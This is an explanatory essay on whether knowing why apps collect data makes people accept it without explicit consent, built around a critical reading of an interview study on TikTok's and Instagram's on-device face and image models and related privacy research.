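# Perceived purpose and the acceptance of data collection without explicit consent

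## What do purpose, acceptance and consent mean here?

Apps, websites and household devices often collect information about their users without clearly asking permission. How much people mind depends partly on what they think the information is for. *Expectation and Purpose* (Lin, Amini and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a blackjack game and a map app that both read a phone's location. Software can detect that both apps do this, but not that people will probably find the map's use more legitimate than the game's.

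A stronger form of the idea appears in *Impressively Scary* (West, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2025), which reports on interviews with 21 social media users in the United States. It found that they were more likely to accept data collection when they understood the data. Some disliked that an app analysed their faces without explicit consent, but still felt they understood why it did so. If this pattern is real and general, it matters for how companies ask for data and whether they ask at all.

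The trouble is that "purpose", "accept" and "consent" each cover several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another. A single example is enough to keep them apart. Take a social media app that estimates the age of whoever is in front of the phone whenever its camera is open, before that person has recorded or posted anything. (The case is close to life: West and colleagues showed their interviewees a model inside TikTok that does roughly this.)

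### What the age estimate is for

The *actual purpose* of the estimate is what the company uses it for. The *stated purpose* is what the company says it uses it for, such as in a privacy policy or press release. The *perceived purpose* is what the user believes, rightly or wrongly, that the company uses it for.

Stated purposes for age estimation are easy to find. In November 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, announced the worldwide extension of an AI system that estimates users' ages. According to Newzroom dot Africa's *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta wants to move people it suspects are under 18 into "Teen Accounts", which limit who can contact them and what they see. Husain's *Instagram to use AI to detect teens hiding their age* reported that the system is aimed at teenagers who sign up as adults. Suppose the company behind the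 camera app gives the same reason.

The company may use the estimate only to protect teenagers, as it says, while the user, who has a low opinion of social media companies, wrongly assumes the purpose is advertising. Or she may believe the announcement while the company quietly passes the estimate to its advertising system as well, so that her belief and the statement agree but are both incomplete. If the company says the estimate is for protection but uses it for advertising, a cynical user who guesses advertising is right, even though the company's statement is false. The stated, perceived and actual purposes can also all differ, as when the company says protection, the user thinks advertising, and the engineers use the number only to fit face filters.

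Sometimes no stated purpose is specific enough to compare with what users believe. West and colleagues read the privacy policies of TikTok and Instagram but could not confidently connect them to the models they had found, so they told interviewees that they did not know what the outputs were for. UW–Madison's *Popular social media apps use AI to analyze photos on your phone*, about the same group's earlier technical work, describes the use of the information as "not totally clear". An interviewee who "understood" why TikTok was analysing faces therefore held a belief that neither they nor the interviewer could check.

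Which sense of purpose matters depends on the question. A user can react only to the purpose she perceives, but what happens to her depends on the actual one. The stated purpose is mainly useful to other people, such as regulators and journalists, who can hold the company to it.

### Seeing a face and guessing an age

"Data collection" can mean capturing an image or *algorithmic analysis*, which is automatic processing that draws conclusions from data, such as a person's age from their face.

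People used to have some excuse for treating these as one thing. *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, a column by the same researchers in Communications of the ACM, explains that AI models once ran on companies' servers, so a picture had to leave the phone before a model could analyse it. Many models now run on the phone itself, so a company can truthfully promise that pictures stay on the device even while it extracts information from them. In 2022, the researchers had found a similar case in which Cisco's videoconferencing program Webex extracted audio measurements from calls while the user was on mute. Cisco stopped after they reported it.

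A person may accept being filmed but object to what a model infers from the image. Plenty of people happily film their own faces but would resent an app that assessed them while they did it. One of West and colleagues' interviewees, the parent of a non-binary child, was angry that TikTok's model guessed people's gender, not that the camera could see a face. Conversely, a user might not mind telling the company her date of birth but still hate the idea of a model running on every frame the camera takes. Another interviewee remembered using his phone in the shower and was bothered that he had been naked.

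An app can also draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate picture. TikTok's model assigned babies and toddlers an average age of 13, according to Communications of the ACM. Whether people mind an app using their camera is therefore a separate question from whether they mind it guessing their age, and a study of only camera use gives little evidence about age guessing.

### Acceptance

*Acceptance* means a favourable or tolerant attitude to data collection, or the behaviour of continuing to use a service despite it. Researchers commonly measure it in three ways. They ask people to rate how comfortable they are with a practice. They calculate the *grant rate*, which is the share of requests that users allow when an app requests access to the phone's camera or location. Or they check whether people keep using the service.

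A user might rate her comfort with the age estimate at one out of five, even though she tapped "allow" months ago and opens the app every evening. These facts don't contradict each other. Her rating concerns only the age estimate, and she loses nothing by giving a low one. She tapped "allow" to give the app access to her camera when she wanted to film her dog. She keeps using the app because of her friends, the videos and habit, and the age estimate only slightly reduces its appeal. A researcher could therefore classify her as a firm objector or a satisfied customer, depending on which measure they report.

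Real people's responses are similarly mixed. In the interviews by West and colleagues, one woman said she used social media for entertainment and distraction and guessed she would keep using Instagram. Another, who had called TikTok's camera analysis creepy, denied the app access to her camera and microphone but did not report deleting it. She refused if acceptance is measured by the grant rate, but she may well have accepted if it is measured by continued use.

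The timing of the question also matters. Two weeks after the last interview, 17 participants answered a follow-up survey, and eight reported that they had changed their behaviour. Four of those eight had said during the interview that they planned no lasting change. The proportions mean little because these are self-reports from very few people, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat a single answer as a person's settled view.

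Some apparent acceptance is *resignation*, which means putting up with data collection because one believes nothing can prevent it. One interviewee felt he had "already been compromised" and doubted that stopping now would make much difference. In a count of active users, he would look the same as a contented user.

### Two ways to expect something

The word "expect" is similarly ambiguous. A *predictive expectation* is a belief about what a company will do with data, while a *normative expectation* is a belief about what it is entitled to do. A user can be sure that the camera app's company profiles her and still think it has no right to. She can also think it fair to estimate ages in order to protect children, and be surprised to learn that the app does it.

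Both kinds appear in *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026), which examined how owners of devices such as smart speakers and televisions reacted to reports of what the devices do with data. Fifteen participants called the practices expected because they saw data sharing as routine or unavoidable. One of them agreed that the practices matched expectations because "all smart devices are using and abusing our data", which does not sound like approval. Another participant wrote that if the makers of a smart TV used data in other ways, "I expect to have been asked for permission". This second expectation is about what the makers should do, whether or not they do it.

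The word "expect" can be ambiguous in research questions too. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Rao, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) reports a study with 240 participants and 16 websites, which found mismatches between what people expected the sites to do with data and what the sites did. When asked whether they expected a website to ask for consent before sharing information, one interviewee said the question was hard to answer because it could mean what should happen or what happens now.

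Rao and Pfeffer (2020), in *Types of Privacy Expectations*, split expectation into four types: what people want, what they think will happen, what they feel they deserve, and what they would tolerate if it had to happen. They asked 1,249 American adults to imagine a bank that collects its customers' health-related browsing "to identify my financial needs and provide service relevant to me". Participants rated their agreement with four statements, one per type, from 0 to 10. The median rating was zero for all four, but the averages differed: 1.48 for thinking the bank will do it, 1.13 for tolerating it, 0.91 for deserving it and 0.84 for wanting it. Rao and Pfeffer estimated that between 29% and 36% of the US online population would give different ratings to what they predict and what they would tolerate.

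The gaps are small, partly because the survey uses a case that nearly everybody dislikes, chosen as a hard test of the paper's idea. The wording is a bigger problem. "I deserve that my bank collect my health-related browsing activity" is peculiar English, and what the customer deserves is only loosely related to what the bank is entitled to do. So the survey gives decent evidence that "expect" has more than one meaning, but much weaker evidence about how many people hold any particular normative expectation. The "don't know" answers may be more telling, because people can have a view about what a company ought to do without knowing what it does. About 12% of participants chose "don't know" for what the bank will do, compared with 4% or 5% for the other statements.

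A user who learns what the age estimate is for should get better at predicting what the app will do, but her view of what the company is entitled to do doesn't have to change. A researcher who counts "I'm not surprised" as acceptance has therefore measured what users predict rather than what they accept. The same ambiguity arises in EU privacy law, which refers to people's "reasonable expectations".

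### Consent

Consent differs from acceptance because it changes what other people may do. In the sense that matters here, consent is an act of giving permission that makes permissible something that otherwise might not be. It "releases people from duties", as Dougherty (2021) puts it in *Consent*. For example, a stranger has a duty to stay out of your house, and inviting them in removes that duty.

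The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing to another's doing something to them, under a certain description. That description can include the purpose. When the user of the camera app taps "allow", she probably has in mind something like "use the camera so that I can take photos and videos". "Use the camera to estimate my age" describes something else the company does with the same frames, and it is far from obvious that her tap covers it.

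Some philosophers treat consent as a state of mind. On their view, a user who silently approves of the age estimate has already consented. Dougherty lists whether consent requires an act among the questions that philosophers still debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "consent" in English can mean either a state of mind or its outward expression, but that consent in medicine seems to need at least some expression, even if that is only a patient's failure to protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe. The outward sense seems more useful for data, if only because a company cannot observe what its users silently think. But anyone who holds the state-of-mind view will find the gap between acceptance and consent narrower than this definition makes it.

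*Explicit consent* is permission that a person gives by a clear statement or action. For example, the camera app might ask whether it may estimate the user's age from the camera, and she taps "yes". EU law also uses the phrase for a stricter form of consent that it requires for sensitive data. *Implied consent*, which philosophers often call tacit consent, is conduct that people commonly understand as permission. If the user picks a filter called "How old do I look?" and points the camera at her own face, her actions show that she agrees to the age estimate, even though she hasn't said so. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both express and tacit consent as actual consent.

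Consent is *absent* when the app estimates her age without prompting her and she has done nothing to signal permission, even if she would not mind.

In ordinary talk, people can confuse implied consent with absent consent. One of West and colleagues' interviewees called Instagram's image analysis "more consensual" than TikTok's because the user has to choose a picture before it starts. Choosing a picture does give the user some control, but UW–Madison reports that Instagram analyses the picture even if the user then discards it. Someone who doesn't know that choosing a picture starts an analysis can hardly mean the choice as permission for one.

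A company might reply that most users would have agreed if it had asked. This is *hypothetical consent*, and doctors appeal to something like it when they treat an unconscious patient whose wishes they cannot discover in time. Critics of such "presumed" consent call it a myth or a fiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Put more mildly, it is a prediction about what someone would say. That prediction is useful in the emergency room because doctors cannot ask the patient, but an app can ask a user whose face is in front of its camera. The company could instead argue that protecting children matters more than asking first. That argument might justify collecting the data without consent, but it would not show that users had consented.

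There is also more than one kind of permission. *The Scope of Consent* observes that consent can alter moral, social and legal norms, and gives the example of asking before you sit next to someone on a train. The other passenger may have no right to keep the seat empty, but politeness still calls for asking. Similarly, tapping "allow" might satisfy the law in some country without settling whether the data collection is morally acceptable, particularly if the user was poorly informed or had no real choice.

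Whether understanding a purpose raises acceptance is an empirical question that surveys, experiments and records of what people tap can help to answer. Grant rates can't settle what that acceptance permits, because that is a moral and legal question. Suppose every user of the camera app learned that the age estimate protects teenagers and kept using the app without objecting. The company would have learned that it was unlikely to lose many customers, but it would still need some reason to think it is allowed to run the estimate without asking them.

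## What did the study behind the claim find?

West and colleagues interviewed their 21 participants in June and July 2024, on their university's campus in Wisconsin. More than 800 people had volunteered in response to a mass email. The researchers chose a group balanced by age, gender, technical confidence and social media habits, but 19 of the 21 had a degree. Each person received $30 for about an hour.

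Participants watched two real AI models inside TikTok and Instagram analyse the participants' own faces and pictures. Most research on attitudes to AI asks people to react to a description.

### What the participants saw

The interviewers began with a short lesson in computer vision, in which each participant trained a simple model to detect whether they were in front of the camera. The interviewers then opened TikTok's camera on a phone they had modified to show the output of the app's model, which ran without anyone switching on a filter or pressing record. The model gave an estimated age and a number called "boy_prob", which was close to one for faces it classed as male and close to zero for faces it classed as female.

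Instagram always came next. Its model runs when a user selects a picture to upload as a Reel, Instagram's format for short videos. *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (West, Thiemt et al., 2024), the technical paper on which the interviews relied, reports that the model scores the picture between zero and one on each of 512 concepts. These include beards and eyeglasses, but also tiramisu, broomsticks and the Great Wall of China. The app then selects the ten highest scores for further processing.

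How either company uses the results is unknown. "We were basically watching the apps in action," Kassem Fawaz, one of the researchers, said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Popular social media mobile apps extract data from photos on your phone*. The researchers could see what went into a model and what came out. They traced TikTok's estimates as far as an encrypted file on the phone, and Communications of the ACM reports no evidence that the data left the device.

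An archived version of TikTok's *Privacy Policy* lists special video effects, content moderation and demographic classification among the reasons for analysing images in users' posts. TikTok may also analyse them to check users' ages. The 2024 paper notes that TikTok's chief executive had discussed age verification before Congress, and ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) reports that TikTok, Meta and others are stepping up their efforts to check ages. The interviewers didn't know which of these purposes applied, so they left participants to guess.

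### What the participants thought the data was for

When asked about social media companies' use of data in general, 13 participants assumed that it was for profit, six that it was to improve the experience, and three that the companies simply wanted to collect data. When asked about computer vision, 15 thought that companies would use it to infer more about their users, and four thought that it was for offering features or improving algorithms. One of the four suggested that Instagram's model might detect nudity.

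The published paper doesn't show that all 15 people mentioned advertising. West (2025) put them under the label "AI/ML is for Advertising" in his lecture slides, *AI Models On Mobile Phones*, but the paper says only that they expected the models to infer more information about users. A company might do that to sell advertising, but also to keep young children off the app. Some participants did mention advertising, including one who expected the models to work out "what would cause me to purchase things".

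Participants based many of these guesses on the business model. One woman reasoned that because Instagram is free, it must be making money from the data. This belief was hard to change. Of the eleven people who discussed whether it mattered that the analysis took place on the phone, six said it would not change their attitude. One participant, P4, said that without proof of where the data went, "I just assume the worst".

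### The evidence for the claim

The claim that people were more likely to accept data collection when they understood the data is the heading of one short section of the paper, which contains little evidence for it. Eight participants disliked the lack of explicit consent but felt they understood why TikTok was analysing the data. One of the 21 participants, P20, immediately guessed that the analysis was for advertisers or to "farm engagement" (keep people using the app). Ten people preferred TikTok's model and seven preferred Instagram's. West and colleagues suggest that more people preferred TikTok's probably because it collected less data and participants felt they understood how the data was used.

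A split of ten to seven is nearly even. If 17 people chose by tossing a coin, a result at least this uneven would turn up about 63% of the time. The two participants quoted in support talked about quantity and didn't mention purpose. P4 said he would be more likely to use TikTok because it was "collecting far less data", and P8 found it "a bit weird" that Instagram was trying to categorise so many things.

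Another part of the paper supports the claim better. P13, a woman over 45, said that not knowing the purpose "makes it harder to be accepting that it's happening". This is close to the claim, but it is one person's account of her own reasoning. She is also the participant who called TikTok's analysis creepy and later blocked the app's access to her camera.

Even a lopsided preference would have been hard to interpret, because the two demonstrations differed in several ways. TikTok's model produced two numbers with familiar meanings, while Instagram's produced more than 500, many of them baffling. TikTok's model ran whenever the camera was open, while Instagram's ran only after the user had picked an image. The order could also have mattered. Seeing TikTok's two numbers first may have made Instagram's 500 seem excessive, but people may also have reacted more strongly to TikTok because they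 were surprised to find a model in the app at all. The interviewers never reversed the order or varied the purpose, so these effects can't be separated.

"Understood" is also ambiguous, since a person can understand the data without understanding its purpose. For example, anyone can read an age estimate without knowing why a company wants it. Nobody could check the participants' guesses about purpose, so the evidence at most concerns their feeling that they understood the purpose.

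Finally, the interviewers asked which model people preferred. A person can prefer one of two models and want neither on their phone.

### The same participants' objections

P20 did not seem to accept TikTok's analysis. He complained angrily that he had "no way of knowing what it's picking up on" and that the app was acting without his consent. West and colleagues attribute his hostility partly to his assumption that TikTok was logging demographics to decide what to promote. The paper thus treats the same kind of guess about purpose as understanding in one part and as a source of suspicion in another. P20 softened after hearing an explanation of local processing, which he said made the practice "a little less malicious" than he had supposed.

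Another participant, P18, also had a clear theory of why TikTok collected data. She thought it was assessing people as customers from the moment they opened the camera, and she called this aggressive. Believing she knew what the data was for gave her something specific to dislike.

Others objected to when TikTok's model ran. P17 pointed out that people might open the camera by accident, without meaning to give anyone data. P19 compared the experience to somebody hacking into a camera in his home. According to the paper, all the participants thought Instagram's model ran in a less creepy way, since the user at least had to choose a picture. That must include the ten who preferred TikTok's model overall. They seem to have weighed the intrusive timing of TikTok's model against how much data Instagram's collected, so their preference is weak evidence about the effect of purpose.

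Reactions to Instagram's scores also fit the claim poorly. Nineteen people found the data random, but eight could still think of uses for it. If understanding made people more accepting, those eight should have been relatively content, but their reactions were mixed. P7 and P10 were uncomfortable because they realised that some labels could reveal where a picture was taken. P15, who couldn't see what the data was good for, was not particularly uncomfortable with the scores because "this doesn't mean anything".

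### What people did afterwards

During the interviews, six people expected to change their behaviour and 15 did not. A summary slide in West's lecture reads "Majority Were Fine With Models", which overstates how accepting those 15 were, because several of them just thought the models didn't affect them. P5 said she didn't open the camera, and P3 said she wasn't on a military base and had no state secrets behind her.

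In the follow-up survey, eight of the 17 respondents reported a change. P5 was using Instagram less and Reddit more, and P19 had cut back on Instagram, where he usually posted his more personal photos. P10 planned to post less identifying information but to keep scrolling. P13 had shared what she learned with her adult children. According to Communications of the ACM, one participant uninstalled TikTok.

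P4's remark that he was more likely to use TikTok is the longest quotation offered in support of the claim, but he later reported using social media less and reducing the apps' permissions to access his data. P20, who had been angry, had expected to change his behaviour but later reported that he hadn't. Neither man's reaction in the interview matched what he later reported doing.

These reports can't show how much the demonstrations changed, because there was no comparison group and an hour of talking about hidden analysis might make anyone warier of their phone. The delay before the survey also varied, because everyone received it two weeks after the study's last interview. The earliest participants could have had almost seven weeks to change their habits, or to forget what they had changed.

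### From a hypothesis to a test

West and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers look for recurring themes in transcripts and treat their own perspective as part of the interpretation. Three researchers coded the first three interviews separately and settled their disagreements in discussion. One researcher then coded the rest, so a figure such as "eight felt they understood" is closer to one careful reader's count than to a measurement. West and colleagues warn that their findings don't generalise to all social media users.

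The study is most useful as a description of how people reason. When people aren't told why an app collects their data, they infer a purpose from how the company makes money. They also consider how much data the app takes, whether they chose when it was collected, and whether the result could hurt them. *Through Their Eyes* (2025), based on interviews with 17 Chinese users about AI that infers personal details from their videos, found some of the same unease, including fears of surveillance and misuse. But more interviews of this kind can't isolate the effect of purpose, which requires keeping the data the same and changing only the reason for collecting it.

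A *vignette experiment*, which randomly varies the details of a described situation, would be a cheap way to start. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) used one to study when people think writers should disclose their use of AI. It varied the purpose of the writing (evaluation, learning or entertainment) and used two scenarios for each purpose so that the results wouldn't depend on a single example.

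Researchers could test the claim about data collection by having every participant read about the same age estimate, made by the same app at the same moment. One group would read nothing about the estimate's purpose. Three other groups would each read one purpose, which would be face filters, protecting children or advertising. Half of each group would read that the app had asked permission, and half that it hadn't. If knowing the purpose helps in itself, even people told about advertising should be more accepting than those told nothing. If only a good purpose helps, protecting children should raise acceptance and advertising should not.

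People in the group told nothing will assume a purpose themselves, probably advertising or profit, and people like P4 may not believe the purpose they read. The researchers would therefore have to ask everyone what they thought the estimate was for. Otherwise, if the advertising group and the group told nothing gave the same answers, the researchers couldn't tell whether purpose doesn't matter or both groups had advertising in mind.

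The questions should also separate the estimate from its uses. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked people how comfortable they were with an AI system having inferred something about them, and separately with specific uses of that inference, including advertising and improving future conversations. A TikTok user might likewise accept an age estimate used to adjust a face filter but object if an advertiser receives it.

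Accuracy and sensitivity need to stay constant as well. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), participants judged what an AI had inferred from their own phones. When the inferences were accurate, people cited accuracy more often to explain their comfort (33.6%) than their discomfort (15.5%). Those who were less comfortable with accurate inferences often said the information was sensitive (65.3%). A live demonstration that estimates one person's age correctly but is off by ten years for another introduces a difference unrelated to purpose.

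Such an experiment would need far more than 21 people. Researchers would need just under 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Vignettes would lose the best feature of the original study, though, because reading about a camera that estimates ages is less vivid than watching it estimate your own. Researchers could recover some of that vividness by building a camera app that really does use the same estimate for different purposes with different users, and telling each user the true purpose. Experiments on phone permissions have already randomised the reasons that apps give, but those apps requested access, which people could refuse, whereas TikTok ran its model without asking.

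## Why might knowing the purpose make people more willing, or less?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that people who read that the age estimate was for face filters accepted it more readily than people who read nothing about its purpose. The filter group may have been relieved to know what the estimate was for. They may have thought filters were a normal thing for a camera app to offer, or they may just like filters. They might even have responded to being given a reason, without thinking much about what it was.

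These explanations make the same prediction about face filters but different predictions about other cases, such as advertising or reasons that give no information. Some evidence also suggests that giving people a reason can make them less willing.

### Less uncertainty

People may worry less about a known use of their data than an unknown one. If so, any credible purpose should make them more accepting, even one they don't much like.

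Knowing the purpose can make people more willing or less, depending on what the purpose is and what they had feared. Imagine a user who thinks the age estimate is equally likely to be for face filters, child protection or advertising. On a scale from zero to ten, she would rate her objection to these uses at zero, two and seven. If she averages them, her objection is three before she knows the purpose. It falls to zero if she learns that the estimate is for filters and rises to seven if she learns that it is for advertising. Advertising would come as a relief only if not knowing bothered her in itself, by more than four points, or if she had feared something worse. P4, the interviewee who assumed the worst without proof of where his data went, might find almost any specific purpose reassuring, provided he believed it.

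Users are often unsure why apps request permissions. In *An (Un)Necessary Evil*, Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 400 UK adults about the permissions that eight popular apps can request. For each app they used at least monthly, participants said whether they understood why it needed each permission and, if so, whether the permission was relevant to how they used the app. The average participant was uncertain about 56% of the requests. Nearly everyone (98%) understood why Google Maps needs their location, but only 9% understood why TikTok needs their calendar.

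Explaining the calendar request wouldn't necessarily make people grant it. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues didn't test whether greater certainty led people to allow more, and their participants regularly used these apps despite their doubts. The researchers also counted people as certain if they were sure a permission was irrelevant to them, which is a good reason to refuse it. In the written comments, one participant refused requests unless they understood the reasons, while another trusted the apps because they made life more convenient.

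The question's wording is also a problem, because it asked whether people understood why the app *needs* the permission. Someone convinced that TikTok wants her calendar for advertising could truthfully answer that she isn't sure why it needs it. The answers therefore mix up knowing the purpose with thinking it proper. People can also feel certain when they know only some of the purposes. In the same survey, 95% said they understood why TikTok needs the camera, but they were probably thinking of filming, not age estimation.

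### Fit with the setting

Another possible explanation is that people care whether the use of their data suits the setting in which they gave it. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, written for social researchers, gives the example that many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

The best-developed version of this idea is *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy or control. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship. Judging this requires specifying five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type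 of information it is, and the condition under which it flows, which Nissenbaum calls the *transmission principle*. Examples of transmission principles in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) include "with consent", "with notice" and "reciprocally".

Here is how the parameters apply to a user who posts a video, and to the app's estimate of her age:

| Parameter | Posting a video | Estimating an age |
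|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | The app, without any action by the user beyond opening the camera |
| Recipient | Her followers and the company | The company, if the estimate leaves the phone |
| Subject | Whoever is in the video | Whoever is in front of the camera |
| Type of information | Pictures and sound | An estimated age |
| Transmission principle | She chooses what to record and post | The model runs whenever the camera is open, without notice |

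The face is almost the only thing in the table that hasn't changed, so a company that defends the estimate by pointing out that users show their faces to the app anyway is ignoring most of the differences. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. People can usually see a passer-by looking at them but can't see who is watching through a camera, a difference that defenders of the cameras overlook when they say that any passer-by could see the same people.

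The recipient is the hardest row to fill in. Nissenbaum uses "flow" to mean the passage of information from one party to another, and researchers found no evidence that TikTok's age estimates left the phone. If they stay there, it isn't clear that anyone receives them. The theory may therefore apply more to what a company does with an age estimate than to the phone's calculation of it, even though some of the interviewees objected to that calculation.

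Purpose is not among the five parameters, but it can enter the theory in three ways, one of which is through the transmission principle. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, treats "for a medical check up" as the transmission principle when a patient shares medical data with a doctor. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) also puts permitted uses under this principle, along with consent and whether somebody bought the information. It objects that much of the theory then depends on the transmission principle. That seems fair, since "without consent, for child protection" and "with consent, for advertising" differ in both consent and purpose, and the theory would put these two important differences under one parameter.

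Another option, which the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged, is to add a sixth parameter for how the data is used. Nissenbaum describes herself as "increasingly persuaded". She worries that one company can get another's data by buying that company, even if rules restrict or forbid the flow of data between them. A limit on use could still apply after the takeover.

Finally, settings have purposes of their own. Healthcare exists to cure disease and relieve pain, among other things, and Nissenbaum judges its norms partly by whether they serve those ends. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which is bad for their own health and sometimes for other people's. Collecting data for a particular purpose can therefore help or hinder the purpose of the setting.

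It is reasonable to predict from contextual integrity that only purposes that fit the context should raise acceptance. The theory is mainly about which flows are appropriate, not how people react to them, but Nissenbaum developed it to explain what people found threatening about new technology, and she accepts that its success depends on doing so. She also reports that in two large vignette studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, people's expectations reflected all five of the theory's parameters. When a description left some of them out, people could interpret it in different ways.

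It is hard to decide which purposes fit an app. Face filters suit a camera app, and protecting children probably suits an app with many teenage users. Advertising looks out of place if the app is somewhere to swap videos with friends, but quite normal if it is a commercial broadcaster. There may also be no settled norm for estimating people's ages before they have recorded anything. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, allow for such gaps and recommend judging the practice by its effects, by wider moral and political principles, and by the purposes of the setting. That is sensible advice for an ethicist, but it makes ordinary users' reactions hard to predict. Researchers who want to test the explanation should first ask one group which purposes fit, then measure acceptance in another. Otherwise they could label every popular purpose as fitting after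 the fact.

### Costs and benefits

People may also weigh the benefits of data collection against its risks, which privacy researchers call the *privacy calculus*. On this account, a purpose makes people more willing if it benefits them or others they care about, and if the benefit outweighs the risk. UC Irvine's *Reconciling Personalization with Privacy* notes that describing the benefits can make people either more or less willing. They may become less willing if the description shows them that the benefit is small.

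*Making Decisions about Privacy* (Knijnenburg and Kobsa, 2013) reviews earlier research and finds mixed evidence on whether benefits and rewards make people more willing to disclose information. In one study, by Kobsa and Teltzrow, people were about 8% more likely to disclose information when they knew the benefits. In another, more people were willing to fill in a marketing survey as the payment rose from $0.60 to $5.40. But Li and colleagues, who studied an online fax service, found that rewards backfired when people thought the requested information was irrelevant to the transaction, and made no difference when it seemed relevant.

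The fax study is hard to explain if people simply weigh costs and benefits, because a reward should then help at least a little. The result makes more sense if people first judge whether a request is appropriate and are suspicious of payment for an inappropriate one. The survey about the bank and its customers' health-related browsing fits this explanation too, since people disliked the idea even though it promised them more relevant service. But they may not have believed in the benefit, because "service relevant to me" sounds a lot like a loan offer when it comes from a bank.

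A better test would use purposes that either fit the app or benefit the user, but not both. Suppose the camera app looked for early signs of illness in its users' faces and told them what it found. That could be extremely useful, but it would be strange for a video app to do. An adult with no particular concern for teenagers, on the other hand, gains nothing from an age check, and the app might mistake her for a 15-year-old, but she may still think the check is appropriate for the app. If people accept the illness detector and reject the age check, benefit matters more to them than fit.

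### The mere form of a reason

Perhaps people barely listen to the reason. The classic evidence is an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier in a New York university library and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and the rest a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The researchers classed the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

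| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script, agreeing when a request came with a reason without attending to what the reason was. When the favour was large, the empty reason had no effect, and people seemed to consider what the reason was.

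The evidence from this famous experiment is thin. The jump from 60% to 93% was the difference between nine out of 15 people in one group and 14 out of 15 in the other. In a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculated that this difference of 33 percentage points had a standard error of 14, so it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty one and 62.5% when given the real one. Gelman also found a recent business book that cites the experiment as evidence that a meaningless reason persuades people as well as a valid one, without mentioning the large favours.

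Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Folkes sent experimenters to photocopiers with different excuses and found that the content mattered. Fewer people agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", and two further studies failed to reproduce the original result. *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) identified only one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues. That study reproduced the effect, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation for both empty and real reasons, but only after the researchers excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications found smaller effects.

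Heino and colleagues also ran their own test, in a setting closer to data collection than a photocopier queue. They asked Finnish vocational students to wear a movement tracker for a week, and 280 of them chose to receive daily text reminders. Half of these students, chosen at random, received reminders that included a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". The reasons made no detectable difference to how long the students wore the tracker, and the results ruled out all but a fairly small effect. However, these students had already agreed to take part, and some may not have read the reminders.

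If the effect is real, it could matter for apps, because tapping "allow" feels like a very small favour. An app that requests the camera "because it needs camera access" gives the same kind of empty reason as someone who asks to use a copier "because I have to make copies". But people follow the script in response to a request, and an app that runs its model silently makes no request. The effect would probably also be weak in a vignette experiment, because participants have to read carefully.

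### A stated purpose as a warning

In all the explanations so far, giving people a reason can make them more willing to disclose data. Knijnenburg and Kobsa found signs that it can also make them less willing. They built a mock-up of a service that recommends phone apps, and told participants that a company called Appy would receive their data. The mock-up made 31 requests, 12 for data about the person's phone and activities, such as location, emails and credit card purchases, and 19 for personal details, such as age, hobbies and income.

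The researchers analysed the answers of 491 people, whom they had randomly divided into five groups. One group saw no justification for the requests. The others saw one of these messages with each request:

- *Useful for you:* the recommendations will be a certain percentage better for you if you share this.
- *Number of others:* a certain percentage of our users shared this.
- *Useful for others:* a certain percentage of our users got better recommendations when they shared this.
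- *Explanation:* we can recommend apps that suit you in a particular way.

Half the participants received the requests for phone and activity data first, and half received those for personal details first. The percentages in the messages were random numbers between 5% and 95%.

People found all but one of the four justification messages helpful, the exception being "number of others". Yet the messages made them less satisfied with the system, and none increased disclosure. *Privacy in Mobile Personalized Systems* (Knijnenburg, Kobsa and Saldamli, 2012) gives the disclosure rates from the same experiment. When the requests for phone and activity data came first, people who saw no justification agreed to 75.8% of them. The rate was 65.5% for people who saw "useful for you", 63.3% for "useful for others" and 62.1% for "number of others".

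Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that the messages carried an implicit warning, because a company that justifies a request implies that the request needs justifying. They compare this with John and colleagues' earlier finding that a professional-looking website can raise more privacy concerns than an amateurish one, apparently because its design reminds people of privacy.

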